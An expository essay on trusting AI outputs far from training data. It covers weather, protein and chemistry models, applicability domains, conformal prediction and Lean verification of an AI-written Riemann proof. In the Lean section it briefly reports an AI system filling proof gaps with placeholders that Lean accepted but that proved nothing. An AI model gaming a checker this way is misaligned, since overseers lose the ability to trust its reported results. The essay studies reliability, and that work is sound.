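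These altered proteins look very familiar by the usual measures. If a protein has 300 amino acids and the researchers change 11 of them, it is still 96% identical to the original. The models erred by treating the altered proteins too much like the originals. Their failures on the 90 unfamiliar ligands were the reverse, because there they had no close example to follow.

A model can be useful for finding drugs even when the structure it predicts is wrong. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* notes that AlphaFold 2's predicted protein structures had seemed less suitable than measured ones for placing known ligands. But when researchers searched for new ligands, both kinds of structure led to similar numbers of discoveries, of similar quality.

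### Materials with an unfamiliar element

Researchers often test models that predict the properties of materials on materials containing an element absent from the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li and colleagues examined many tests of this general type and found that most were not particularly difficult for the models, even though such tests appear to require extrapolation.

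To find out why, they compared the materials by the features that a network had learned, instead of by a single label such as the element. They compressed these features with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in very few dimensions. For each test material **x**, they then estimated how densely the *n* training materials **x**₁, …, **x**ₙ surrounded it. Apart from a constant factor, the estimate is

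(1/*n*) Σ exp(−|**x** − **x**ᵢ|² / 2*h*²),

where *h* sets how far the influence of each training material reaches. A training material at the same point as **x** adds 1 to the sum, one at a distance of *h* adds 0.61, and one at 3*h* adds only 0.01.

In one supposedly out-of-distribution test, 92% of the test materials were within the region covered by the training data, so Li and colleagues conclude that the test measured only interpolation. Within tests, predictions also tended to be worse for materials in regions where training data was sparse than in regions where it was dense.

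The 92% figure depends on how the data are plotted in two dimensions. Such plots can mislead, as Balestriero and colleagues showed with the corners of a cube, and most of the 92% might well fall outside the hull of the training data if all the features were used. But density predicts which materials the model gets wrong, which is a better reason to trust this measure than the plot itself. The hull did not predict errors for images.

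### Familiar mechanisms in new places

In all three fields, the labels people give new cases were a poor guide to how hard the cases were to predict. The models could draw on similar cases with different labels when predicting strong cyclones in another ocean, record rain in Dubai and compounds of an element missing from the training data. These successes count as recombination because the network has to apply a familiar mechanism in an unfamiliar setting.

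The models did worse when the mechanism went beyond their training examples, as when tropical cyclones became stronger than any in training, or when a ligand and its pocket had no close counterpart there. Similarity scores can miss another type of novelty, seen in the altered pockets, where a small change to a familiar case reverses the correct answer. The AI ensembles forecast record heat well, but it is the hardest case to classify as interpolation or extrapolation because nobody has yet separated the records that resemble past heat elsewhere from those that don't.

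The models' confidence often did not reveal their errors. The failed forecasts for Hurricane Lee all underestimated its strength, and Sun and colleagues write that the model gave "no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". Training the model five times from different random starting values didn't help, because the same storms were missing from the training data each time.

Confidence scores were not much more useful for the unfamiliar ligands. For Protenix and OpenDDE, the pose with the highest confidence score was correct slightly less often than an average pose. *Pyrite* (2026), from a team with its own commercial model, likewise reports that the confidence scores of three public co-folding models were barely better than chance at ranking poses of the same ligand. These results don't show whether low confidence in every pose can identify a difficult ligand.

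The AI weather ensembles did better. Wessel and colleagues found that, over a whole year, WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied almost exactly as many heat records as occurred, with a ratio of observed to predicted records of 0.97. For the physics-based ensemble, the ratio was as high as 1.48. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's cyclone forecasts still gave an inaccurate range of possible outcomes.

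## Whether distance from known cases can serve as a warning

Chemists, political scientists and ecologists had to decide how far to trust predictions about unfamiliar cases long before language models began to write proofs. Researchers in all three fields have developed rules for comparing a new case with known ones before relying on a prediction. Some of these rules have better evidence than others that errors grow once a case is further from the known ones than the rule allows.

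### Where a prediction about a chemical counts

Testing chemicals for toxicity is slow and expensive, so regulators accept some predictions from quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which estimate a chemical's effects from its structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) require such a model to come with "a defined domain of applicability", the range of chemicals for which its predictions have a stated reliability. *Merging Counter-Propagation and Back-Propagation Algorithms* quotes a standard definition of this domain, which adds that a model should ideally make predictions only inside it, "by interpolation not extrapolation".

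The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) explains how regulators apply the rule. Developers can choose how to measure distance, but regulators first check that the domain is described clearly enough to tell whether a given chemical falls inside it. If the chemical is clearly outside, they normally disregard the prediction, even if the model is otherwise good. Near the boundary, they look at other evidence, such as the model's record on similar chemicals.

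*An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* (2026) shows one way to do this. The model predicts how strongly a molecule blocks thrombin, a protein that makes blood clot. The researchers list the small structural fragments in each molecule and calculate the similarity of two molecules as

fragments that both contain / fragments that at least one contains.

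If two molecules have 40 fragments each and share 30, their similarity is 30/50, or 0.6. A new molecule's distance from the data is 1 minus its similarity to the closest training molecule. The boundary is the average of this distance among the training molecules plus three standard deviations, which comes to 0.587. A molecule is outside the domain if its similarity to every training molecule is below about 0.41.

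Two other recent models have domains of this general kind. The one in *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* estimates how easily chemicals pass from the blood into the brain, and *Odor-Sight* predicts whether a molecule has a smell. All three made larger errors outside their domains. One log unit in this table is a factor of ten:

| Model | Test cases outside | Typical error inside | Typical error outside |
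|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 76 of 1,038 | 0.93 log units | 1.19 log units |
| Blood–brain barrier | 13 of 212 | 0.44 log units | 0.96 log units |
| *Odor-Sight* | 40 of 420 | 9.2% wrong | 15.0% wrong |

The thrombin result is the most convincing. *R*² was 0.60 inside the domain and about zero outside it, where the model did no better than guessing the average. (The paper doesn't give the error outside the domain, but it follows from the other figures.) But accuracy was already falling well inside the boundary. From the least to the most similar quarter of the test molecules, *R*² was 0.26, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.75, and the quarter that scored 0.49 was entirely inside the domain.

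The other two results are weaker. The blood–brain study classified four of its 13 outsiders as such because the model's errors on them were large, which makes the comparison partly circular. That criterion also can't serve as a warning, because applying it requires knowing the right answer. *Odor-Sight* got only six of its 40 outsiders wrong. If the true error rate were the same outside as inside, chance alone would produce at least six errors about one time in six.

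Older work covers more kinds of molecule. Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, compared possible warning signs on 20 data sets. The two that proved useful were the similarity of the closest training molecule and the number of close neighbours.

The rule does not always work. *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* (2026) tested a model on 209 PFAS, the industrial chemicals often called "forever chemicals", and found that accuracy was about the same at every distance from the training data. The way distance was measured may be part of the reason. Of the 209 chemicals, 54 had the same list of fragments as at least one other, which made the distance between them zero even though their carbon chains could differ in length. When two such chemicals had both been through the same laboratory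 test, their results were opposite in 37% of cases.

### Questions that history cannot answer

Political scientists often ask what would have happened if a country had been a democracy, or had stopped being one. A statistical model will return an answer however strange the question. If a simple model estimates that one more year of education adds $1,000 to a person's income, it also predicts that 50 more years would add $50,000. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) proposed two checks for such questions that use only the data, not the model.

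Their data describe countries year by year, with measurements such as infant mortality, openness to trade and degree of democracy. To ask about a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996, a researcher takes the real measurements for that year and changes only the ones for democracy. The first check is whether the altered case lies in the convex hull of the real ones. The software only has to find out whether suitable weights exist, so it never constructs the hull and finishes in seconds. The second check measures the distance between the altered case **x** and each real case **y** as

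(1/*K*) Σ |*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ| / *r*ₖ,

where *K* is the number of measurements and *r*ₖ is the range of measurement *k* in the data. A distance of 0.3 means that the two cases are 30% of the way across the data from each other, on average. The researcher then counts how many real cases are near the altered one.

For 1996, a democratic Saudi Arabia and an autocratic Canada are both outside the convex hull of the data. An autocratic Poland in 1990 is inside it, because the data include autocracies that resembled Poland in other ways. King and Zeng then switched every autocracy to a full democracy and every full democracy to an autocracy. Only 28% of the 5,814 altered cases were in the hull, although political scientists had been studying such changes for half a century.

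King and Zeng also proved why distance matters. Suppose two models, *g*₁ and *g*₂, give the same prediction at a point **c** in the middle of the data, and their predictions change by at most *L*₁ and *L*₂ per unit of distance. Then

|*g*₁(**x**) − *g*₂(**x**)| ≤ (*L*₁ + *L*₂) × distance from **c** to **x**.

The greatest possible disagreement between models grows with distance from the data. This describes how much the choice of model could matter, not measured errors. A narrow confidence interval is therefore no reassurance far from the data, because it assumes that the model is right.

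The best evidence on measured errors comes from Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda's *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020). They trained three standard kinds of model on 109 datasets and scored them from 0 to 1 on test cases inside and outside the hull. The average scores inside and outside were 0.82 and 0.78 for the first kind, 0.85 and 0.76 for the second, and 0.88 and 0.82 for the third. Errors rose outside the hull, but most predictions there were still good. They also note that the hull test becomes useless once there are more measurements per case than there are cases.

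This weakness had already caused a dispute in political science. In *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2008), Sambanis and Michaelides used simulations to show that King and Zeng's checks often give a warning when there is no risk of bias. King and Zeng replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009) that their checks may be too cautious, but that knowing this requires assumptions the data cannot confirm. Both sides have a point. A researcher who knows the shape of the relationship, as with the falling stone, can safely go beyond the hull but also has little need for the warning.

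### Maps with blank areas

Ecologists measure soil or wildlife at some places and use models to fill in the rest of the map. One global map of soil worms included predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia without samples from either. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) proposed marking the "area of applicability", where a model's error should on average match its error in testing.

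They start by putting variables such as rainfall and temperature on a common scale. They multiply each one by its importance to the model, so that differences the model ignores hardly count. Then they calculate a dissimilarity index for every place on the map:

distance to the nearest training case / average distance between training cases.

Meyer and Pebesma base the boundary on cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly leave out one group of training cases, train the model on the rest, and test it on the group they left out. They calculate the index for each training case using only cases from other groups, because the model is trained only on those groups before it is tested on that case. The boundary is the value that 95% of the training cases fall below.

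For example, the four measurements of the falling stone, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds, are 1.67 seconds apart on average across all pairs. If the experimenter leaves out one at a time, its nearest neighbour is always 1 second away, so the boundary is 1/1.67 = 0.6 and the model applies from 0 to 5 seconds. At 10 seconds, the nearest measurement is 6 seconds away and the index is 6/1.67 = 3.6, which is a clear warning. But the index gives no warning about changes in things that nobody measured. For a stone on the Moon at 2.5 seconds, it is only 0.3, because gravity is not one of the inputs.

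Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe, for which they knew the right values everywhere. Inside the area, the average error matched the error in cross-validation, and outside it was much higher. In one example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected error was 0.08 and the true errors were 0.07 inside and 0.38 outside. They chose the 95% rule to produce the match inside in these same simulations, so the match is not independent evidence. The simulated values depended entirely on the climate variables in the data, and Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between distance and error in messier problems.

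The size of the area depends on how large an error the user will accept. Another simulation used 500 samples grouped in 50 clusters. When the researchers left out samples at random, the expected error was 0.021, but this applied only close to the clusters, where the true error was 0.024. When they left out whole clusters, the expected error rose to 0.039 and applied over a much larger area, where the true error was 0.043.

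A single nearby training case can be an outlier. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore adds a count of the training cases close enough to support each prediction.

### What is missing for frontier models

Applying any of these rules requires the training data, a measure of distance and checked cases at different distances. For most frontier models, only the developer has the training data.

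A measure of distance is harder to obtain, even for the developer. Nearly every new text falls outside the convex hull of the training data, so the hull doesn't help. Word matching misses reworded sources, and it rates a proof with a wrong sign as very close to the correct version, so the measure would have to compare problems rather than answers. Chemists have not agreed on one measure even for molecules, which have a definite structure, and nobody has a list of fragments for comparing ideas like those used to compare molecules.

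Whether distance is measured between wholes or between parts matters especially for recombination. *Odor-Sight* measures novelty atom by atom. The cancer drug imatinib as a whole is unlike anything in the model's training data, but it counts as inside the domain because the surroundings of its atoms are familiar. A proof that combines known lemmas in a new way would similarly be far from the literature when compared as a whole, but close to it when compared step by step. Which distance gives the better warning depends on whether errors come from the steps or from the way they fit together.

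Lauren Williams's remark about the unsolved First Proof problems hints that distance from the literature matters for frontier models too, but she made it after seeing the results. The organisers could test this by checking whether the novelty ratings contributors recorded beforehand predicted which problems the models failed to solve.

### Confidence, disagreement and activations

Without a measure of distance, users have to rely on signals from the model. *PROFIS*, a paper on drug design, gives two reasons why a classification can be unreliable. The case may be far from the training data or close to the line between two categories. A confidence score mainly reflects how close the case is to that line, so a network can be confident that the leopard-print sofa is a leopard.

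The simplest signal from a language model is its own assessment of its answer. This is a poor guide on hard problems, partly because so few of the answers are right. Suppose a system answers 700 open problems and gets 63 right. A checker that accepts every right answer and rejects 78% of the wrong ones still accepts 140 wrong answers, so 69% of the answers it accepts are wrong. These figures are close to the real ones for Aletheia on the Erdős problems. On homework problems that the system nearly always solves, nearly all the answers the same checker accepts would be right. Right answers are rarer far from known cases, so a confidence signal has to be much better at separating right answers from wrong ones to be as useful there.

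A user can also put the same question to a model several times, or to several models, and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. The evidence from chemistry is mixed. Tetko, Sushko and colleagues (2008), in *Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis*, compared six warning signs on twelve models of toxicity to a single-celled organism, and found that disagreement within an ensemble of models best separated small errors from large ones. But *Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds* (2018) reports that disagreement did not identify large errors in predicted melting points. On Meyer and Pebesma's simulated map, disagreement between the model's 500 decision trees did not match the true errors, while the dissimilarity index matched them fairly well (a correlation of 0.71).

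Disagreement between models shows only where their training left the answer open. Models with the same gap in their data can all make the same mistake, as the five weather networks trained without strong cyclones did. Repeated answers from one language model have even more in common, because the same network produces them all. On the problems where the model trained with ProRL kept giving wrong answers after reinforcement learning, agreement between its attempts would have been misleading.

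A third approach is to examine the network's activations, the numbers that its units produce while it works. *Odor-Sight* recently tested this on a small scale by measuring how unfamiliar each molecule appeared in the activations at different layers. When a molecule that the network got wrong was compared with one it got right, the first appeared less familiar 74% of the time at the third layer, but only 51% of the time at the final layer, which is about chance. The information about novelty had disappeared by the time the network produced an answer, which suggests that activations can contain warnings that the answer does not.

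Researchers can train similar detectors on a language model's activations, using answers that people have already marked as right or wrong. But the detector is also a model, and it can be applied to cases unlike its training data. If it was trained only on answers to school problems, its classification of an attempted proof of an open conjecture is as much an extrapolation as the proof.

### Intervals with a guarantee

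Conformal prediction promises more than a warning. It turns a model's past errors into an interval that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a developer has 99 checked cases that the model did not train on. The developer sorts the errors on these cases by size, takes the 90th smallest, *q*, and reports every new prediction as

prediction ± *q*.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than *q*. This works for any model, because a bad one gets wide intervals. For questions with a few possible answers, the method gives a set of answers instead of an interval.

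The guarantee depends on the new case being exchangeable with the checked ones, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. A new case far from the checked ones breaks this condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the cases where people most want it. The 90% is also an average. If 5% of cases are unusual and the intervals miss every one of them, the overall rate can still be 90% if the intervals cover 94.7% of the ordinary cases.

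Separate guarantees for separate groups would solve this, but each group would need enough checked cases. The PFAS study tried this for active and inactive chemicals. Its strictest version had only about 20 chemicals for calibration, of which about four would typically be active. A new active chemical has a one in five chance of being harder to classify than all four, so no cut-off based on those four can give a 90% guarantee. The study had to use a cautious fallback for about 74% of the laboratory tests, and describes the whole exercise as exploratory. A developer who wanted a guarantee for proofs of famous conjectures would have the same problem, since there are few checked examples and each conjecture is unlike the others.

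### Making models report it

In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022), Xuenan Cao and Yousefzadeh, who measured how far test images lie from the hull, recommend that models automatically log their extrapolation and report its extent. For example, if a medical model was trained only on patients aged 25 to 60, the doctor should be told that a prediction for a 70-year-old falls outside that range. Their paper *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (2022) suggests clauses for American and European AI laws to require such reporting.

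The proposal makes good sense for the medical model, where the doctor can understand the warning and act on it. It works less well for images or text. The proposal defines extrapolation by the hull, so a warning would appear on almost every output, and people would soon ignore it. Reporting the extent of extrapolation is better than a yes-or-no warning, but only if errors grow with the distance reported.

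A developer could test whether distance predicts error by sorting checked test problems by their distance from the closest training text and publishing the error rate at each distance, as the thrombin researchers did for molecules. If the error rate did not change with distance, as was the case for the PFAS, the developer would have little reason to report that distance to users.

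## What each answer implies for trusting an unchecked output

Most people who use an AI model will never see its error rates sorted by distance from the training data. They may still have an opinion about whether models interpolate or extrapolate, and it is tempting to draw conclusions from that opinion about answers nobody has checked. Four such arguments sound plausible:

- Models always extrapolate and still do well, so their answers to unfamiliar questions deserve trust.
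- Models only recombine sound parts, so their answers are safe.
- Models only recombine, so they cannot be right about anything new.
- Models have produced new ideas, so their judgement carries over to new fields.

None of these conclusions follows.

### Outside the hull, but familiar

The argument that models always extrapolate and do well relies on image networks that label most test images correctly, even though practically all of those images lie outside the convex hull of the training data. But the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they were a familiar kind of case. The argument changes the meaning of "extrapolate" from going outside the hull to handling distribution shift, which those tests did not measure.

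The weather networks trained without strong cyclones show the difference. Each input map contains far more numbers than there are maps in the training data, so almost every forecast started from a point outside the hull. This includes the good forecasts of ordinary weather as well as the bad ones of Hurricane Lee.

### What 1,000 correct answers are worth

Suppose someone checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers from a model and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

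(1 − *p*)^1,000.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The checker can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 0.3% for cases of the same kind.

Now suppose that 995 of the 1,000 cases were textbook exercises and only five were research problems. For research problems, the record consists of five correct answers, and it allows a much higher error rate:

| Checked cases of the new kind, all correct | Highest error rate compatible with the record (95% confidence) |
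|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

A model's overall record could easily obscure a high error rate on research problems. A model that gets 40% of them wrong still has about an 8% chance of solving all five in the record. Because research problems are only 0.5% of the cases, a 40% error rate on them would add 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate.

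The calculation assumes that someone has already decided which cases are of the same kind. If research problems in algebra and geometry count as different kinds, even the five correct answers have to be split between them.

### A bound with a hidden term

Theorists have tried to extend a record on old cases to new ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for models that answer yes or no. Apart from a small term for the limited size of the samples, it is

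error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + *D* + λ.

Two rules of the type the model could have learned may disagree at different rates on the old cases and the new ones. *D* is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of such rules. λ is the smallest sum of the error on old cases and the error on new cases that a single rule of this type can achieve.

The proof uses the rule with the smallest total error, *h*\*. On the new cases, the model's error is at most the error of *h*\* plus the share of cases on which the model and *h*\* disagree. That share is at most *D* higher than on the old cases. On the old cases, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share on which they disagree is at most the sum of their errors.

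Anyone with a sample of new cases can estimate *D* by counting disagreements, without knowing the right answers. But λ includes the error of *h*\* on the new cases, which can't be calculated without those answers. *ODD* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, describes them as labels "which we do not have". If we had them, we could count the model's errors directly.

Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' email and applied to a new user's. Suppose the new user is a mortgage broker. Mortgage messages make up 10% of everyone's email, and they are spam for all the old users but not for the broker. The broker's email otherwise looks the same as everyone else's, so *D* is 0. The filter is wrong on 2% of the old users' messages, none of them about mortgages. Any single rule for mortgage messages is wrong for either the old users or the broker, so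 λ is 10%. The bound on the filter's error for the broker is 2% + 0 + 10% = 12%, which would also be its actual error. Nobody could have found the 10% by comparing the two sets of email without knowing which messages the broker wanted.

When new cases do look different, *D* is also a problem. If two possible rules agree on every old case and disagree on every new one, *D* is 1 and the bound allows the model to be wrong on every new case. The curves for the falling stone raised the same difficulty. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, note that bounds of this type are usually vacuous in practice.

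Their own method keeps the model fixed and searches for a simple rival rule that agrees with the model on old cases and disagrees with it as much as possible on new ones. They assume that the truth is no worse for the model than this rival. The resulting bound on the model's error held in nearly all their tests on images, even when accuracy had dropped by as much as 70%. However, the method needs a sample of new cases and bounds only the average error on them, so it cannot be applied to a one-off problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

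Every such method needs an assumption because, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows in its proofs, two different sets of right answers can fit everything observed and still imply different error rates for the same model. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, add that where old and new cases don't overlap, the older theory's term for a change in the correct rule is not well defined. Researchers can estimate the replacement they propose, but only if they have right answers for the new cases as well as the old ones.

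### Bismuth and wax

Rosenfeld and Garg mention in a footnote that the question of when to trust a method that has always worked so far is centuries old, and cite Hume. Hume argued that nothing justifies the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Logic doesn't justify it, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience doesn't either, because the past success of such inferences is a reason to rely on them only if we already accept that what worked before will work again.

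In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton (2003) argues that "all induction is local", meaning that particular facts justify inductions in each area, rather than a general rule. He compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91 °C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but the first is so reliable that chemistry books print melting points based on a few measurements, while the second is weak. This is because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures.

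Norton (2009) argues in *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction* that this dissolves Hume's problem, since there is no universal rule left to justify. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, discusses Richard Dawid's objection that some inductions seem reasonable even though no local fact supports them. One could also object that we learned the facts about elements by induction too. But even if Hume's problem remains, Norton's advice to look for a fact that makes the new cases like the old ones before extending a record is useful.

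Mathematics problems, medical questions and forecasts may each be too varied for a model's success on some to be good evidence about the rest, just as the melting point of one wax is a poor guide to that of another. Even when the cases are uniform, the model may not treat them that way. Weak and strong cyclones obey the same equations, so a physicist has good grounds for reasoning from one to the other, but the networks trained only on weak cyclones had not learned those equations. Extending a model's record to new cases therefore also requires a fact about the model, for instance that it has handled similar transfers before.

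### Sound parts joined wrongly

The claim that recombination is safe fails even when every part is sound. The rule √*a* × √*b* = √(*ab*) is correct for positive numbers, and so is the definition of √−1 as a number whose square is −1. Together they appear to give

−1 = √−1 × √−1 = √((−1) × (−1)) = √1 = 1.

The mistake is in how the parts are combined, where the rule for positive numbers is applied to negative ones. The gardener who adds the effects of water and fertiliser may make the same type of mistake, and an image generator can combine genuine patches of trousers into a pair with three legs.

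If a long proof has 200 steps and a model gets each one right 99.5% of the time, independently, the whole proof is right only about 37% of the time. Someone who spot-checks ten steps will usually find no errors.

Models also don't always take their parts from the literature. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that AI proofs tend to rebuild results from basic elements where people would cite an established theorem. A reader has to check those rebuilt results again, whereas a cited theorem has at least had other readers. The literature contains errors too, so even a part taken from it can be wrong.

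The argument is partly right, because when a proof is built from lemmas that have already been proved, a reviewer only has to check how they are combined. Recombination can therefore make an output easier to check, but it does not justify skipping the check.

### New and correct

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample to the claim that recombination can never be right about anything new. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they have "full confidence" in the proof, and Yau thinks it combines known methods. If he is right, recombination produced a correct answer to a famous open question. Otherwise, the model, or Alpöge, did more than recombine.

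An output can be new even when all its parts are old. A pocket calculator, for example, applies a fixed rule to familiar digits, yet it can return the correct product of two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

One correct novel output is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot produce one, but it doesn't make the next output likely to be correct. Most of the answers to Erdős problems that passed Aletheia's own checker were fundamentally flawed. An unchecked proof from such a system may be right, but it is more likely to be wrong.

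Whether a proof came from a human or an AI does not determine whether it is correct. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes a 940-page rival to an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written entirely by a human, Alessandro Masullo. About ninety people and their coding agents translated Masullo's proof into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

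### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean's kernel, the program at its core, checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. It has no training data and applies the same rules to familiar and unfamiliar steps. Once a proof passes, how far it is from the model's training data doesn't affect whether the formal statement is proved.

Distance can still matter to whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first sight:

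for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

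Checking a statement takes more work when it uses concepts that Lean's libraries lack. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library. The company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena reports that its author had met no one who claimed to have checked all these definitions carefully, and it calls the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. Readers therefore have to rely more on the translation into Lean when the concepts are less familiar, and that translation may itself be an unchecked output.

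Sometimes the Lean code doesn't cover the main result at all. According to Xena, this is true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results from October that came with such code. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes an attempt to put the disproof of the unit distance conjecture into Lean. The AI system filled the gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team succeeded only by assuming the two deepest results about number systems that the proof uses, so its theorem is conditional on them.

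The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed much stricter tests. It uses Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no gap in the proof is covered by an extra axiom.

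That leaves the possibility of a fault in the kernel. AI agents found bugs in it in the summer of 2026, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains how Lean's developers responded. They added several alternative kernels, including con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Bugs in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so there is also a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to have the same bugs.

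Claude wrote both the proof and con-leche, one of the kernels that accepted it, the latter under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Kernels by other authors also accepted the proof, so the check does not depend only on Claude's work. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Very little doubt remains about the theorem, and that doubt is unrelated to how the model found the proof.

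### Proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede, who would not call the Lean version a proof at all, also argue that people who understand a proof don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because they can in principle go through the argument themselves. Mathematicians' proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but readers who grasp the ideas can find and repair them. With millions of lines of code that nobody has read, people have to rely on the software and on those who ran it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) likewise distinguish a proof's formal correctness from its epistemic value, meaning how well it serves the purposes of proofs in mathematics.

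The objection is right about understanding. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Understanding also matters for trust, because a Lean check covers only one exact statement. To judge whether a slightly different statement also holds, a reader needs to know which assumptions the result depends on, and the check does not explain that.

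The objection is, however, a weak reason to doubt the theorem. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check, and De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians have to trust each other outside their own specialities. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that the opacity of deep learning sets it apart from the traditional computing that mathematicians have long used in proofs. That is a good reason not to believe a theorem just because a network produced it, but here people rely on the kernel, and they know the rules it follows.

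Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that people already use programs nobody understands, such as networks that tell cats from dogs. The only reason to trust such a network is its record, whereas every step of the Riemann proof has been checked. The proof therefore deserves more trust, even though it is just as hard to understand.

People can also come to understand a proof later. McBurnett lists a 73-page account in which Jimmie Adriazola identifies the steps taken on trust, and an interactive proof map that Bartosz Naskręcki linked to the code. Within ten days, Axiom had extended the method to more number systems, although the extension still depends on three published theorems. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* suggests that readers may get used to AI proofs because their style is partly predictable.

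*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Levent Doğan, who asks why AI should become very good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. The essay replies that it doesn't assume this, and argues only that mathematicians should wait for the explanation before they accept a proof. That may be sensible for a journal or a prize committee, but someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true has no reason to wait for an explanation.

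### From theorems to advice

A model that has new ideas doesn't necessarily have good judgement in new fields. In mathematics, proof checkers and mathematicians can separate good attempts from bad ones, so even a low success rate can produce a long list of correct theorems. In its October release, OpenAI presented full solutions to only about 6% of the problems it had given its model. Suppose a model has 100 ideas for economic policy and six of them are good. If nobody can tell which six, a minister who adopts one at random has a 6% chance of picking a good one.

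Training differs too, because a program can score an attempt at a mathematics problem but not a housing policy. Developers have to reward something else, such as people's opinion of the answer, and people can like bad advice. Success in mathematics is still some evidence of ability elsewhere, because careful reasoning and wide knowledge are useful in most fields. But in Norton's terms, to infer good policy judgment from good proofs we would need a fact that connects the two, and skill in reasoning is only part of what judging a policy requires.

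How soon a track record can fill this gap depends on the type of output. Weather forecasts are unchecked when issued, but a year of daily forecasts gives 365 checked results. Forecasts of wars or financial crises take longer to check, and the events differ more from each other. It takes 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most 5%. If each case takes five years to resolve, developers will have replaced the model long before anyone has checked its answers.

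Even waiting may not show whether a model's policy advice was good. A government sees what happened under the policy it chose, but not what would have happened under the alternatives. If the economy grew, it might have grown anyway. Similarly, if a laboratory drops a line of research on a model's advice, it will probably never find out whether that line would have succeeded. A record of the model's research judgement based only on the projects that went ahead leaves out every good idea the model rejected.

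Park proposes requiring AI systems to state the claims on which an important decision depends in a form that a machine can check. Part of the advice could then be checked in the same way as a Lean proof. Suppose a model recommends a plan for evacuating a town and proves that no other plan is faster on the given map. The town can then rely on the calculation, however unusual the plan looks. But Park concedes that a valid proof can have false premises or answer a badly specified question. If the plan uses a bridge that has closed since the map was made, it will fail even though the proof is valid.
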